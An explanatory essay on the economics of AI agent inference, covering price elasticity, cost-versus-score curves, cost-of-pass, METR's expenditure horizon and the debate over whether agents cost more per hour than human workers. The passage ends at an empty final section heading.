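Spending is price times quantity, so a lower price raises total spending if use grows by more than the price falls. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, written here as ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and the price falls by a factor of k:

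**new spending = old spending × k^(ε − 1)**

If the price falls fivefold and elasticity is 0.5, use rises 2.2-fold and spending falls by 55%. With an elasticity of 1, use rises fivefold and spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 11-fold and spending more than doubles.

An elasticity above 1 is plausible for AI because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. A company that wouldn't pay $50 to have an agent check each small change to its software might pay $1. Users can also spend the savings on longer reasoning or more attempts at the same task.

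The Jevons paradox occurs when greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource, as William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the rise in AI spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox" because compute costs are falling while total spending climbs. But the same pattern would appear if prices had no effect and people spent more because the models had improved or more companies had learned to use them. You and Bye distinguish between these last two causes and find that both have contributed to revenue growth.

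Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that price cuts caused only a small part of its growth. According to Nolan, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue would otherwise have been $17.6 billion, so these cuts lowered the average price by about 3.4%. Measured at the old prices, sales rose by 52%. If the price cuts had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 12, which is implausibly high. This calculation leaves out any improvement in what customers got for each dollar, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from cheaper capability.

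Zhu's price index, which held capability constant, did not fall between January and July 2026, while the two companies' combined revenue roughly tripled, so lower token prices can hardly explain the increase. The falling cost of completing a task might explain it, because at a given level that cost fell much faster than the price of a token.

A randomised experiment would provide the best evidence on how lower prices affect total spending. A provider could offer a discount on an unchanged model to randomly chosen customers and compare their spending with that of other customers. The comparison would have to include spending with competing providers, because a customer who moves $1,000 of work from one company to another has not raised total spending.

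Researchers could also study past price cuts. When Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5.1's price for stored input, the 40-step agent task described earlier became 40% cheaper, falling from $5.87 to $3.53. Spending on such tasks would rise only if customers ran over 66% more of them. If the cut caused an increase of that size, growth in use should have sped up soon afterwards, and by more than it did for similar models whose prices had not changed. If use instead jumped after a better model was released at the same price, as Willison suspects happened inside OpenAI in July, the likelier cause would be the model's greater capability.

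## How to separate cheaper capability from higher spending

On release, a new model can both make old work cheaper and raise the maximum amount worth spending. This is possible because a model usually scores higher when more is spent on each task, so its performance is a curve rather than a single point, with score plotted against spending per task.

In a note on metrics from July 2026, METR writes the curve as s(x), the score that an agent reaches after spending x. The curve also gives the spending needed to reach a chosen score. Spending can be measured in tokens, time or money, but only money can be used to compare models with different token prices, or a model with a person. The total should include every cost of the attempt, because an agent that tests its ideas by training small models may spend more on rented chips than on its own tokens.

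The curve also depends on the test. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on their expert-knowledge questions, scores rose by 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points without that feedback.

### Three measures and an invented example

People usually reduce the curve to one of three numbers:

- **Score at the plateau:** the score at which more spending has almost stopped helping.
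- **Score at a fixed budget:** the score after spending a set amount, such as $10 per task.
- **Expenditure at a fixed score:** the least money that reaches a set score. For the cheapest model on sale, this is the fixed-capability price.

The following scores are invented. They show the share of tasks that an older and a newer model complete at three budgets.

| | $1 per task | $10 per task | $100 per task |
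|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Newer model | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Before the newer model came out, the best available score was 40%, at $10 per task. The fixed-capability price, which is what a customer content with 40% pays, has since fallen tenfold to $1. But the best score is now 70% and costs $100 per task, so a customer who always buys the best result pays ten times as much as before.

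The size of the improvement also depends on the budget. The newer model is ahead by 15 points at $1 and at $10, but by 30 points at $100. The older model never reaches 70%, so it has no spending figure for that score. The newer model is still improving at $100, so its plateau is unknown.

Real prices show the same pattern. While the price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the cost of running the best-scoring model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They explain this with a simple case. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next gain in score takes 100 times as much of it, the bill for the best score rises tenfold:

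**change in the bill = growth in inference used ÷ fall in the price of inference = 100 ÷ 10 = 10**

### What each measure hides

The plateau score leaves out cost. Two models with the same plateau look equal even if one gets there for $1 and the other for $100. Testers also have to decide how flat a curve must be to count as a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues set the limit at a gain of one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, none of six models had levelled off on command-line tasks at 10 million tokens, and none of ten had on a set of hacking challenges at 50 million. A curve can also flatten because the test cuts the model off after a certain number of turns or hours.

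A tester's spending while looking for a plateau is a poor estimate of the cost of reaching it. Ord asked METR for the costs behind its time horizons and learned that METR's total spending on a model is sometimes just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more.

Most published tests use a fixed budget, perhaps because it always produces a number, but they don't show what happens at other budgets. The table gives the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured when they went beyond the usual limits. The last column converts each gain to a common scale, assuming that scores rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens.

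| Test | Usual limit | New limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
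| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software tests improve little when budgets rise above their usual levels. On TerminalBench, the gain was small mostly because the budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench scores were climbing almost as steeply as those on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

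Holding the budget fixed shows how much progress remains without higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly rise in scores among models on the Pareto frontier, then estimated it again with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, the rise was about half as fast at constant cost. Starting from 50%, scores would reach about 79% after a year on the original trend and about 66% on the constant-cost trend.

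On the mathematics and software benchmarks, progress was only 15–20% slower when cost was held constant. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of inference. That is hard to reconcile with Ord's evidence that such training helps largely by making models write more. The result for science also depends on the choice of models. Controlling for cost made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, though that sample is too small to be conclusive.

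The spending needed to reach a fixed score is the right measure for a buyer with a fixed job, but it is infinite for any model that cannot do the job. It also misses work that becomes possible for the first time, so it would capture all progress only if new models did the same work as old ones for less money. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six sets of tasks. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six sets, and on five they succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve. They needed fewer output tokens per solved task on only four.

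### The cost of a correct answer

None of these measures charges for failure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

**cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds**

If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts and costs $4 on average. This average is the cost-of-pass, and it is infinite if the model never succeeds.

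The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and a customer can stop at the first success only if they can recognise it. The formula also has to be applied to one problem at a time. In the invented example, the older model completes 25% of tasks at $1 per attempt. That score could mean that it has a one-in-four chance on every task, in which case the cost-of-pass is $4 for every task. It could also mean that the model always completes the same quarter of the tasks and always fails the rest. A correct answer then costs $1 on the tasks it can do, and it never completes the others, however much the customer spends.

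Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by including a human expert as an option. For each problem, they count the cost of the model or the expert, whichever is cheaper, then average across problems. On the 2024 AIME, the average cost per problem was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert as the options, and $2.03 when the reasoning model o3-mini replaced GPT-4o. Most of the $14.01 probably pays for the expert, since GPT-4o could solve few of the problems, so the figure is a poor guide to what GPT-4o itself costs to run.

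They also tested taking a majority vote over several answers and having the model revise its own work, two common ways of spending more on a problem. These methods rarely justified their cost. Extra spending can therefore raise a model's score while making each correct answer more expensive.

### Counting the same gain twice

Ord's figures for parameters and tokens per task already reflect many of the gains in algorithmic efficiency, because they describe models that developers built with the improved methods. Estimating the growth in cost by multiplying these figures and then dividing by the efficiency gains would count many of those gains twice.

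In an invented example, an old model has 100 billion active parameters and uses 10,000 tokens on a task, while a newer, better model has 200 billion and uses 40,000. Between the two models, the cost per useful FLOP has halved, and better training methods have cut the computation needed to train a model to any given capability to a quarter of what it was.

- The new model does 2 × 4 = 8 times as much computation per task.
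- Each operation costs half as much, so the bill is 4 times as high. If the old model cost $1 per task, the new one costs $4.
- Dividing by the fourfold training gain would bring the estimate back to $1, but the provider still has to pay for $4 of computation.

The training gain did save money. If model size grows with the square root of training computation, the old methods would have needed a model twice as large, with 400 billion active parameters, to get the same result, and the task would have cost $8. The developer has already made that saving by building the smaller model.

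Training efficiency belongs in the calculation when the model's size is unknown, as when predicting what the old model's work would cost now. By the same square-root rule, the new methods can match the old model with 50 billion active parameters. With half the parameters and half the cost per operation, the task costs $0.25. The fourfold gain in training efficiency only halves the cost, so dividing by four to account for it would be wrong here too.

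*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measured this effect of better methods on prices. It found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three months, a 16-fold fall per year, while the price of matching GPT-3.5 halved every 2.6 months, a fall of about 24-fold per year. The price fell partly because the models shrank, so multiplying the two rates to get a fall of almost 400-fold would count the smaller models twice. Cheaper chips, better serving and thinner margins have to explain only the remaining factor of about 1.5. These rates describe the market up to 2024.

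How much smaller a model can get without losing capability also depends on the kind of work. Bojie Li tested 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 on obscure facts. If the trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* applied to facts, models of a given size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6, which Li could not distinguish from zero. Someone who needs a model to recall rare facts unaided therefore can't expect to switch to a much smaller one, and has to rely on cheaper chips and serving to lower costs.

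Each kind of improvement enters the cost identity in a particular place:

| Improvement | Where it appears | Divide the bill by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods and data | fewer active parameters for the same score | no, if the parameter count is the actual one |
| Training a model to write less | fewer tokens | no, if the token count is the actual one |
| Mixture of experts | fewer active parameters than total ones | only if the calculation started from total parameters |
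| Caching | cheaper repeated input | only if the token count includes repeated input |
| Cheaper chips, larger batches, fewer bits per parameter | lower cost per useful FLOP | yes, once |

The mistake can reverse a conclusion. By the rough estimates given earlier, the computation in a frontier task grows 6- to 7.5-fold a year, while the amount of agent work a dollar of chips can do grows 2.6-fold. The computing cost of the task would then grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, or less if serving software also improved. Dividing again by a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would turn that growth into a fall of 4–23% a year.

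### Where an agent stops being cheaper than a person

Plotting people's scores against spending lets us compare them with agents at every budget. Agents often do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because they quickly find the improvements they can and then stall. METR (2026) therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress.

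METR tried to separate cheaper capability from higher spending in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on changes that added up to a 9.8% speedup, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 because they had been too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

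The agents started from record 78, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including rent for 32 chips. Each of the six runs used a different model, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparently faster solution at least 40 times. In the reruns, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speedup of about 1%.

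Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of this money. A cheaper setup would hardly change the horizons, though, because once an agent stops making progress, its horizon is roughly its total speedup multiplied by the human cost of each 1%, however little the agent spent. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how much money the agent saved. If an agent found a 1.3% speedup for $500 (an invented price), a human would need about $3,300 to match it, and the saving would be $2,800. If the agent went on to spend the whole $3,300 without further progress, it would save nothing.

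Running a stalled agent again doesn't double the gain, because it tends to look for the same kinds of improvement. Both leading models spent much of their effort adjusting numerical settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected several others as too closely fitted to the exact target. Counting only the acceptable changes, the speedups were about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which would have cost $2,250 and $1,250 in human labour.

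The human cost is the weakest part of the estimate. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over 18 records, or 28 hours per record. METR left this out, and including it would roughly double the cost of that person's records. METR recalculated the two best horizons with other values:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
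| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost produces a 120-fold change in Opus 4.8's horizon. METR says the models' ranking stays roughly the same, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. The $14,400 is also more than the agent's budget limit, so the figure presumably rests on the assumption that more spending would have brought no further progress. The test is good evidence that these agents found small, real improvements and then stalled, but the dollar figures could easily be several times too high or too low.

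Newer models have since done much better on related work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing for AI, later ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

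Those results do not give an expenditure horizon, because they don't include spending in dollars and the models worked for different lengths of time. Fable 5 took 8.7 days to reach its result, while Opus 5 took 2.9. Judging by the step counts after 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap by then and Opus 5 about 36%, a lead of about 5 points compared with 28 in the final ranking.

If agents become better than people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. The horizon is also unstable when the curves are almost parallel, because a small error then moves the crossing a long way. METR's note on metrics offers a ratio that works in both cases: the human's cost of reaching a fixed score divided by the agent's. None of these measures covers people working with agents, which is how most research with AI is done.

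The shape of the curves also affects what total spending can reveal. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, considers a company that keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. At that point:

**expenditure ÷ value = elasticity of value with respect to expenditure**

The elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If it is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for staff (invented figures), $1 million yields $10 million of value when spent on agents and $2 million when spent on staff. Agents would then account for half of the spending and 83% of the value. Spending on agents can therefore be small even when their benefit is large, if their returns diminish as steeply as Cunningham believes.

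### How to read a claim about AI costs

1. Find out what the claim holds fixed. "Ten times cheaper" means something only for a stated score or task, and "ten times more expensive" often compares an old best model with a better new one.
2. Check the unit. A price per token has to be multiplied by the tokens used, and a price per attempt has to be divided by the chance of success.
3. Look for scores at several budgets. If there is only one, ask whether the older model could have reached the same score with more money, and whether the newer one was still improving when the test stopped.
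4. List the costs included. Claims often leave out repeated input, failed attempts, chips for experiments, or the time of the person who checks the result.
5. If the claim starts from model size, use active parameters and actual token counts, then divide only by the fall in the cost per useful FLOP. If it starts from prices, make no further deduction for chips or algorithms.
6. If the claim compares AI with people, recalculate it with the human cost halved and doubled, and see whether the conclusion changes.
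7. Check which models the tester used and when. A price for a newly reached score may be several times too high a year later.

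## Whether AI agents are becoming dearer than human labour

An agent's bill can rise every year while its work becomes cheaper relative to a person's, because the tasks it completes are also getting longer. Ord therefore asked, in the essay with the 4,000-fold and 100,000-fold growth figures, how the "hourly" cost of agents was changing. He defined it as:

**hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon**

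An AI agent's hourly cost is the inference cost of a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If Claude Opus 4.1, which has a time horizon of two hours, did a two-hour task for $10 (an invented price), its hourly cost would be $5, even if it finished in 15 minutes. Dividing the hourly cost by a person's hourly pay gives the cost ratio, which is the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of paying a human to do it.

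If tasks at METR's time horizon become three times longer each year and cost three times as much, the hourly cost stays level, but if they cost nine times as much, it triples. The time horizons would then increasingly describe work that agents can do, but at a price few people would pay. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

### How Ord read METR's chart

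To estimate a horizon, METR usually runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

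Ord worked from a chart on METR's page about GPT-5. It shows how each agent's horizon grows as METR lets it spend more per task, with both quantities on logarithmic scales. He analysed it in four steps:

1. He took the human line as the standard. It is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The human rate is $120 an hour at best.
2. He drew lines of constant hourly cost. On this chart they all slope upwards at 45 degrees, and lines further to the left mean cheaper work.
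3. For each agent, he found the cheapest of these lines that touches its curve. The point where they touch is the "sweet spot", where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and beyond it the horizon grows more slowly than the spending.
4. He marked a "saturation point" further along, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it is closer to what METR's published horizons measure.

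| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

GPT-5's cost per task rises steeply towards the plateau. It is about $10 at a 45-minute horizon and $240 at a two-hour horizon, so a horizon 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 costs almost three times as much as a person and still fails half the time.

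Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. A later METR chart, which measures spending in tokens and includes more models, shows a similar link between horizon and spending.

Ord himself listed several weaknesses. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, so their true costs may be several times lower. If the estimate for o3 were three times too high, its $350 figure would fall below the human rate. Some curves also rise sharply at the end because certain models do not answer until the last possible moment, so they must have been making progress while the curve looked flat. The chart covers few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a correlation. By February 2026, he was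 describing the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

Epoch AI objected that every model in the chart was state of the art at its release, so the chart cannot show how quickly the same work becomes cheaper afterwards. If the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, work that starts at $350 an hour will fall to $120 an hour in six to eight months. Ord also expects costs to fall, but he worries that the wait will lengthen if each new capability starts out more expensive, relative to human labour, than the one before.

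### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that people confuse two reasons for rising inference bills. Agents may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. He uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from the second kind of spending.

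The invented figures below show the difference, with human labour at $120 an hour.

| | Task length | Agent's cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $4 | $120 | 3% |
| Newer model, larger task only | 4 hours | $16 | $480 | 3% |
| Newer model, larger task and more spending | 4 hours | $160 | $480 | 33% |

The bill rises in both newer cases, but a developer could repeat only the first kind of improvement indefinitely without making the agent less competitive. With the second kind, another tenfold rise in the cost ratio would make the agent more than three times as expensive as a person.

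Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to grow roughly in line with task length at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, the agent needs disproportionately more computation. A better model moves that point to longer tasks and may also be somewhat cheaper at every length. In areas where answers are easy to check, he thinks agents might continue to progress past that point, but inefficiently, for example by using eight times the computation for tasks twice as long. The ratio of the agent's cost to a person's would then quadruple with each doubling in length. An agent that started at 3% of a person's cost would cost more than the person before its tasks were eight times as long.

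Greenblatt's charts use made-up data, and he only "suspects" that most progress in 2025 came from AI doing larger tasks at a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost, with the gold medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. The benchmark study by Gundlach and colleagues provides some real evidence, because the human cost of a fixed set of problems does not change from one model to the next. It found that higher spending explained little of the progress in mathematics and software, which fits Greenblatt's view, but more of the progress on science questions, which fits it less well.

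### The cost ratio in METR's run data

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong applies Greenblatt's distinction to METR's published records of individual runs. For each model, the analyst selected the tasks the model completed that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. The analyst estimated the inference cost of each run from its token count and divided it by the human cost in METR's data.

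Current frontier models typically cost about 3% as much as a person doing the same task, or $3.60 for an hour of work that would cost $120 from a person. This ratio showed no upward trend across successive models. Among the tasks that a model completed, the longer ones had lower cost ratios than the shorter ones, though the analyst thinks this is probably because models succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

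The analyst also calculated how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. This "affordable" 50% horizon is the greatest task length at which:

**chance of success × chance that a successful run stays within the limit ≥ 50%**

Suppose a model completes 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of its successful runs stay within the limit. It then completes 56% of the tasks within the limit, so its affordable horizon is longer than two hours. If it completes 60% of three-hour tasks and the same share of successful runs stays within the limit, the figure is 48%, so its affordable horizon is slightly shorter than three hours.

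The chance of success falls with task length, while the chance of staying within the spending limit rises, so the analyst fitted a separate curve to each. For models released since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The strictest cap, $3.75 for each hour of human work, excludes some models altogether, but enough recent ones meet it to keep the trend almost unchanged.

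This result is stronger evidence against Ord's conclusion than the 3% figure is. If progress had depended on rising cost ratios, a strict cap on them should have slowed the trend considerably.

### Dividing a budget by a horizon

The analyst attributes the disagreement to Ord dividing the wrong cost by the horizon. METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, not what it actually spends on tasks at its horizon. METR counts every run that has not finished within that budget as a failure.

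The fitted horizon depends on all the tasks, including those much longer than the horizon. When a larger budget lets an agent complete a few eight-hour tasks, the 50% horizon gets longer, even if its results on two-hour tasks stay the same. In the analyst's data, GPT-5's horizon rose from about two hours to about three and a half once the budget passed $10, mainly because of successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

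Suppose that an agent spends $3 per hour of human work on every task, and needs to pass some four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours. Its budget must be at least $12 per task. Dividing $12 by 1.6 gives $7.50 an hour, two and a half times what the agent actually spends. In practice, runs on tasks of the same length also vary in cost, and the budget has to cover the expensive ones, which widens the gap.

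GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while on the chart a horizon in that range corresponds to a budget of more than $10. Using updated data, the analyst found that a version of Ord's method gives hourly costs of $5 to $59 across models, or 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one. Even the inflated figures are below $120 an hour, so the claim that some agents already cost as much as people seems to have depended largely on the o1 prices.

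The criticism of Ord's division is right, but the budget still matters to a customer who must choose one dollar limit for a mixed set of tasks. A limit of $1.29 would have cut off half of GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours. A limit that grows with the length of the task avoids most of this problem, but the customer has to estimate that length in advance.

### Failed runs

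The 3% figure covers only successful runs, but customers pay for failures too. If an agent succeeds half the time and failures cost the same as successes, each success costs 6% of the human price. When the analyst included failed runs, median costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed little for most other models. There was still no upward trend.

Failures can cost much more than successes when an agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or rebuilding a program from examples of its output. Tasks that a model did not solve accounted for between 83% and 99% of its total cost. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37, at an average cost of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it did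 not. Including the failures, it cost about $820 per solved task.

If failures also cost 6.6 times as much as successes on METR's tasks, and half the runs failed, the cost per success would rise from 3% of the human cost to about 23%, so the agent would still be cheaper than a person. This is a rough upper estimate, because the tasks Astra failed were probably harder than the ones it solved, while METR's failures near the horizon are on tasks of similar length.

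Trying again also becomes expensive on tasks well beyond the horizon. The same discussion thread links to an earlier model of Ord's in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need. If r is the cost ratio of a single attempt, t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon, then:

**cost ratio per success = r × 2^(t ÷ T)**

If each attempt costs 3% of the human price and the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, a success costs 6% of the human price at the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That rises to 24% at three times the horizon, 96% at five times and about 31 times the human price at ten times. Ord has since accepted that the failure rate probably drops as a task goes on. If success declines as slowly as one reanalysis suggests, an agent would cost as much as a person at about 15 times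 its horizon instead of five.

Like cost-of-pass, this formula does not work for tasks an agent always fails. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could predict which tasks the agent would always fail would save most of the money it spends on failed attempts.

### How reliable the 3% is

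The inference costs are estimates because METR's data give only a total token count for each run. The analyst multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter. This treats half the tokens as output, but agents usually read far more than they write. At Claude Opus 5's prices, the average would be $15 per million tokens, about 17 times the roughly $0.90 per million for an agent with good caching.

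The analyst found the estimates reasonable when compared with a few runs for which METR had recorded the exact cost. This suggests that METR's totals leave out much of the repeated input. If the totals do include it, the true cost ratios are lower than 3%. The error would be larger for newer agents that take more steps, so it could hide a fall in the cost ratio more easily than a rise.

METR's spending limits bias the figure in the other direction. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, David Rein of METR said its agents had recently been limited to around 8 million tokens per task. He thought this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person to do the longer tasks, although he did not know the exact costs. If so, METR would have stopped any run on a long task before it cost more than about 10% of what a person would, so the low cost ratio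 on long tasks is partly a result of how METR ran the test. But time horizons kept growing under this limit, which supports the view that progress did not require agents to approach human cost.

The human costs are uncertain too. METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed, which excludes the cost of failed attempts. The contractors know less about a project than someone who works on it every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert with that background. If a regular employee needed a third of the contractor's time (an invented figure), the cost ratio would triple to 9%. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.

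None of these corrections alone brings the ratio close to 100%, though several together might do so for some models. The trend is less sensitive to such errors, because it doesn't change if every model's cost is off by the same factor. Differences between scaffolds, the software that runs each agent, could distort the trend more, because METR has used different scaffolds for different models. The analyst found no data to correct for this, but thinks scaffolds would have to change costs several-fold to matter.

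The greatest gap is the lack of results for the newest models. METR considers its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range in May 2026. Astra cost $101 per solved task, about 80 times the typical cost of GPT-5 on tasks of one to two hours. If human labour costs $120 an hour, Astra would cost 3% as much as a person only if the tasks it solved took a person 28 hours on average, and about 11% if they took eight hours. Li and colleagues also ran every model at a very high reasoning setting, so the models might have solved some of the same tasks at cheaper settings.

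The choice of model can change the cost ratio as much as several months of progress. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long research and development tasks in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, and cost $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 and cost $16.50. A study that follows only the top scorer would record more than five times the cost for a gain of less than two points out of a hundred.

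### Cheap or impossible

In his note on spending, Cunningham, who works at METR, makes the broader claim that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Extra spending on an agent solves many problems at first, but then stops solving more. If he is right, an agent that can do a job but costs more than a person, as o3 appeared to in Ord's chart, should be rare.

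Cunningham separates three versions of the claim:

- At every level of spending, a 1% increase brings a smaller proportional gain from agents than from people.
- Agents have a ceiling on what they can achieve, and it is lower than any ceiling for people.
- For each task, an agent is either cheaper than a person or unable to do it at any price.

He prefers the first version, because testing the other two would require spending enormous sums on tasks that agents seem unable to do. The note is short and contains little evidence of its own.

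METR's data fit the claim reasonably well. Successful runs are usually far cheaper than a person, and GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. In the NanoGPT test used to measure METR's expenditure horizon, agents also made early progress and then stalled. But evaluators rarely let an agent spend more than a person would cost, so they would seldom find a task that an agent can do only at a higher price. The gap that Cunningham describes could partly reflect these spending limits.

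McFadyen and colleagues found that scores keep rising at large token budgets, which is consistent with his argument. With good caching, 10 million tokens cost about $9 at Opus 5's prices, as much as four and a half minutes of a person's time at $120 an hour. An agent can still be improving at that budget and stop improving long before it costs as much as a person. The results show that agents keep improving at larger budgets than many published tests imply, but not whether they stop before or after they cost as much as a person.

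### Waiting, checking and total spending

A cost ratio based on token prices leaves out the time users spend waiting for the agent. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) estimates the cost of that time. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $1.24 per task on a set of software problems that it always solved. Valuing waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour raised the cost to $4.62. The extra $3.38 covers about six minutes of waiting, which would cost about $7.20 at the average wage of a software developer. A user who does other work in the meantime loses much less.

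Checking the result may cost more than either tokens or waiting. In an invented example, an agent uses $3.60 of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour. It succeeds half the time, and each result takes a person 15 minutes to check. If that person's time costs $120 an hour, each attempt costs $33.60, so a success costs $67 on average, or 56% of the human price. Tokens make up about a tenth of this. Halving token prices would save less than $4 per success, while halving the checking time would save $30. An agent with a cost ratio of 3% can therefore save a company far less than 97%.

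Some companies reportedly spend more on AI than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that his team's computing cost far more than its employees (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). His team works on deep learning, so the bill may include experiments as well as agents. A software engineer in Stockholm similarly said that he probably spent more than his salary on Claude.

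Such spending is compatible with a low cost ratio. An engineer who earns $960 a day and spends $1,000 a day on agents, at $3.60 for each human hour of work, would get about 280 hours' worth of completed work a day. The size of the bill does not show whether anyone needs that much extra work.

### Where the two sides agree and what would settle the rest

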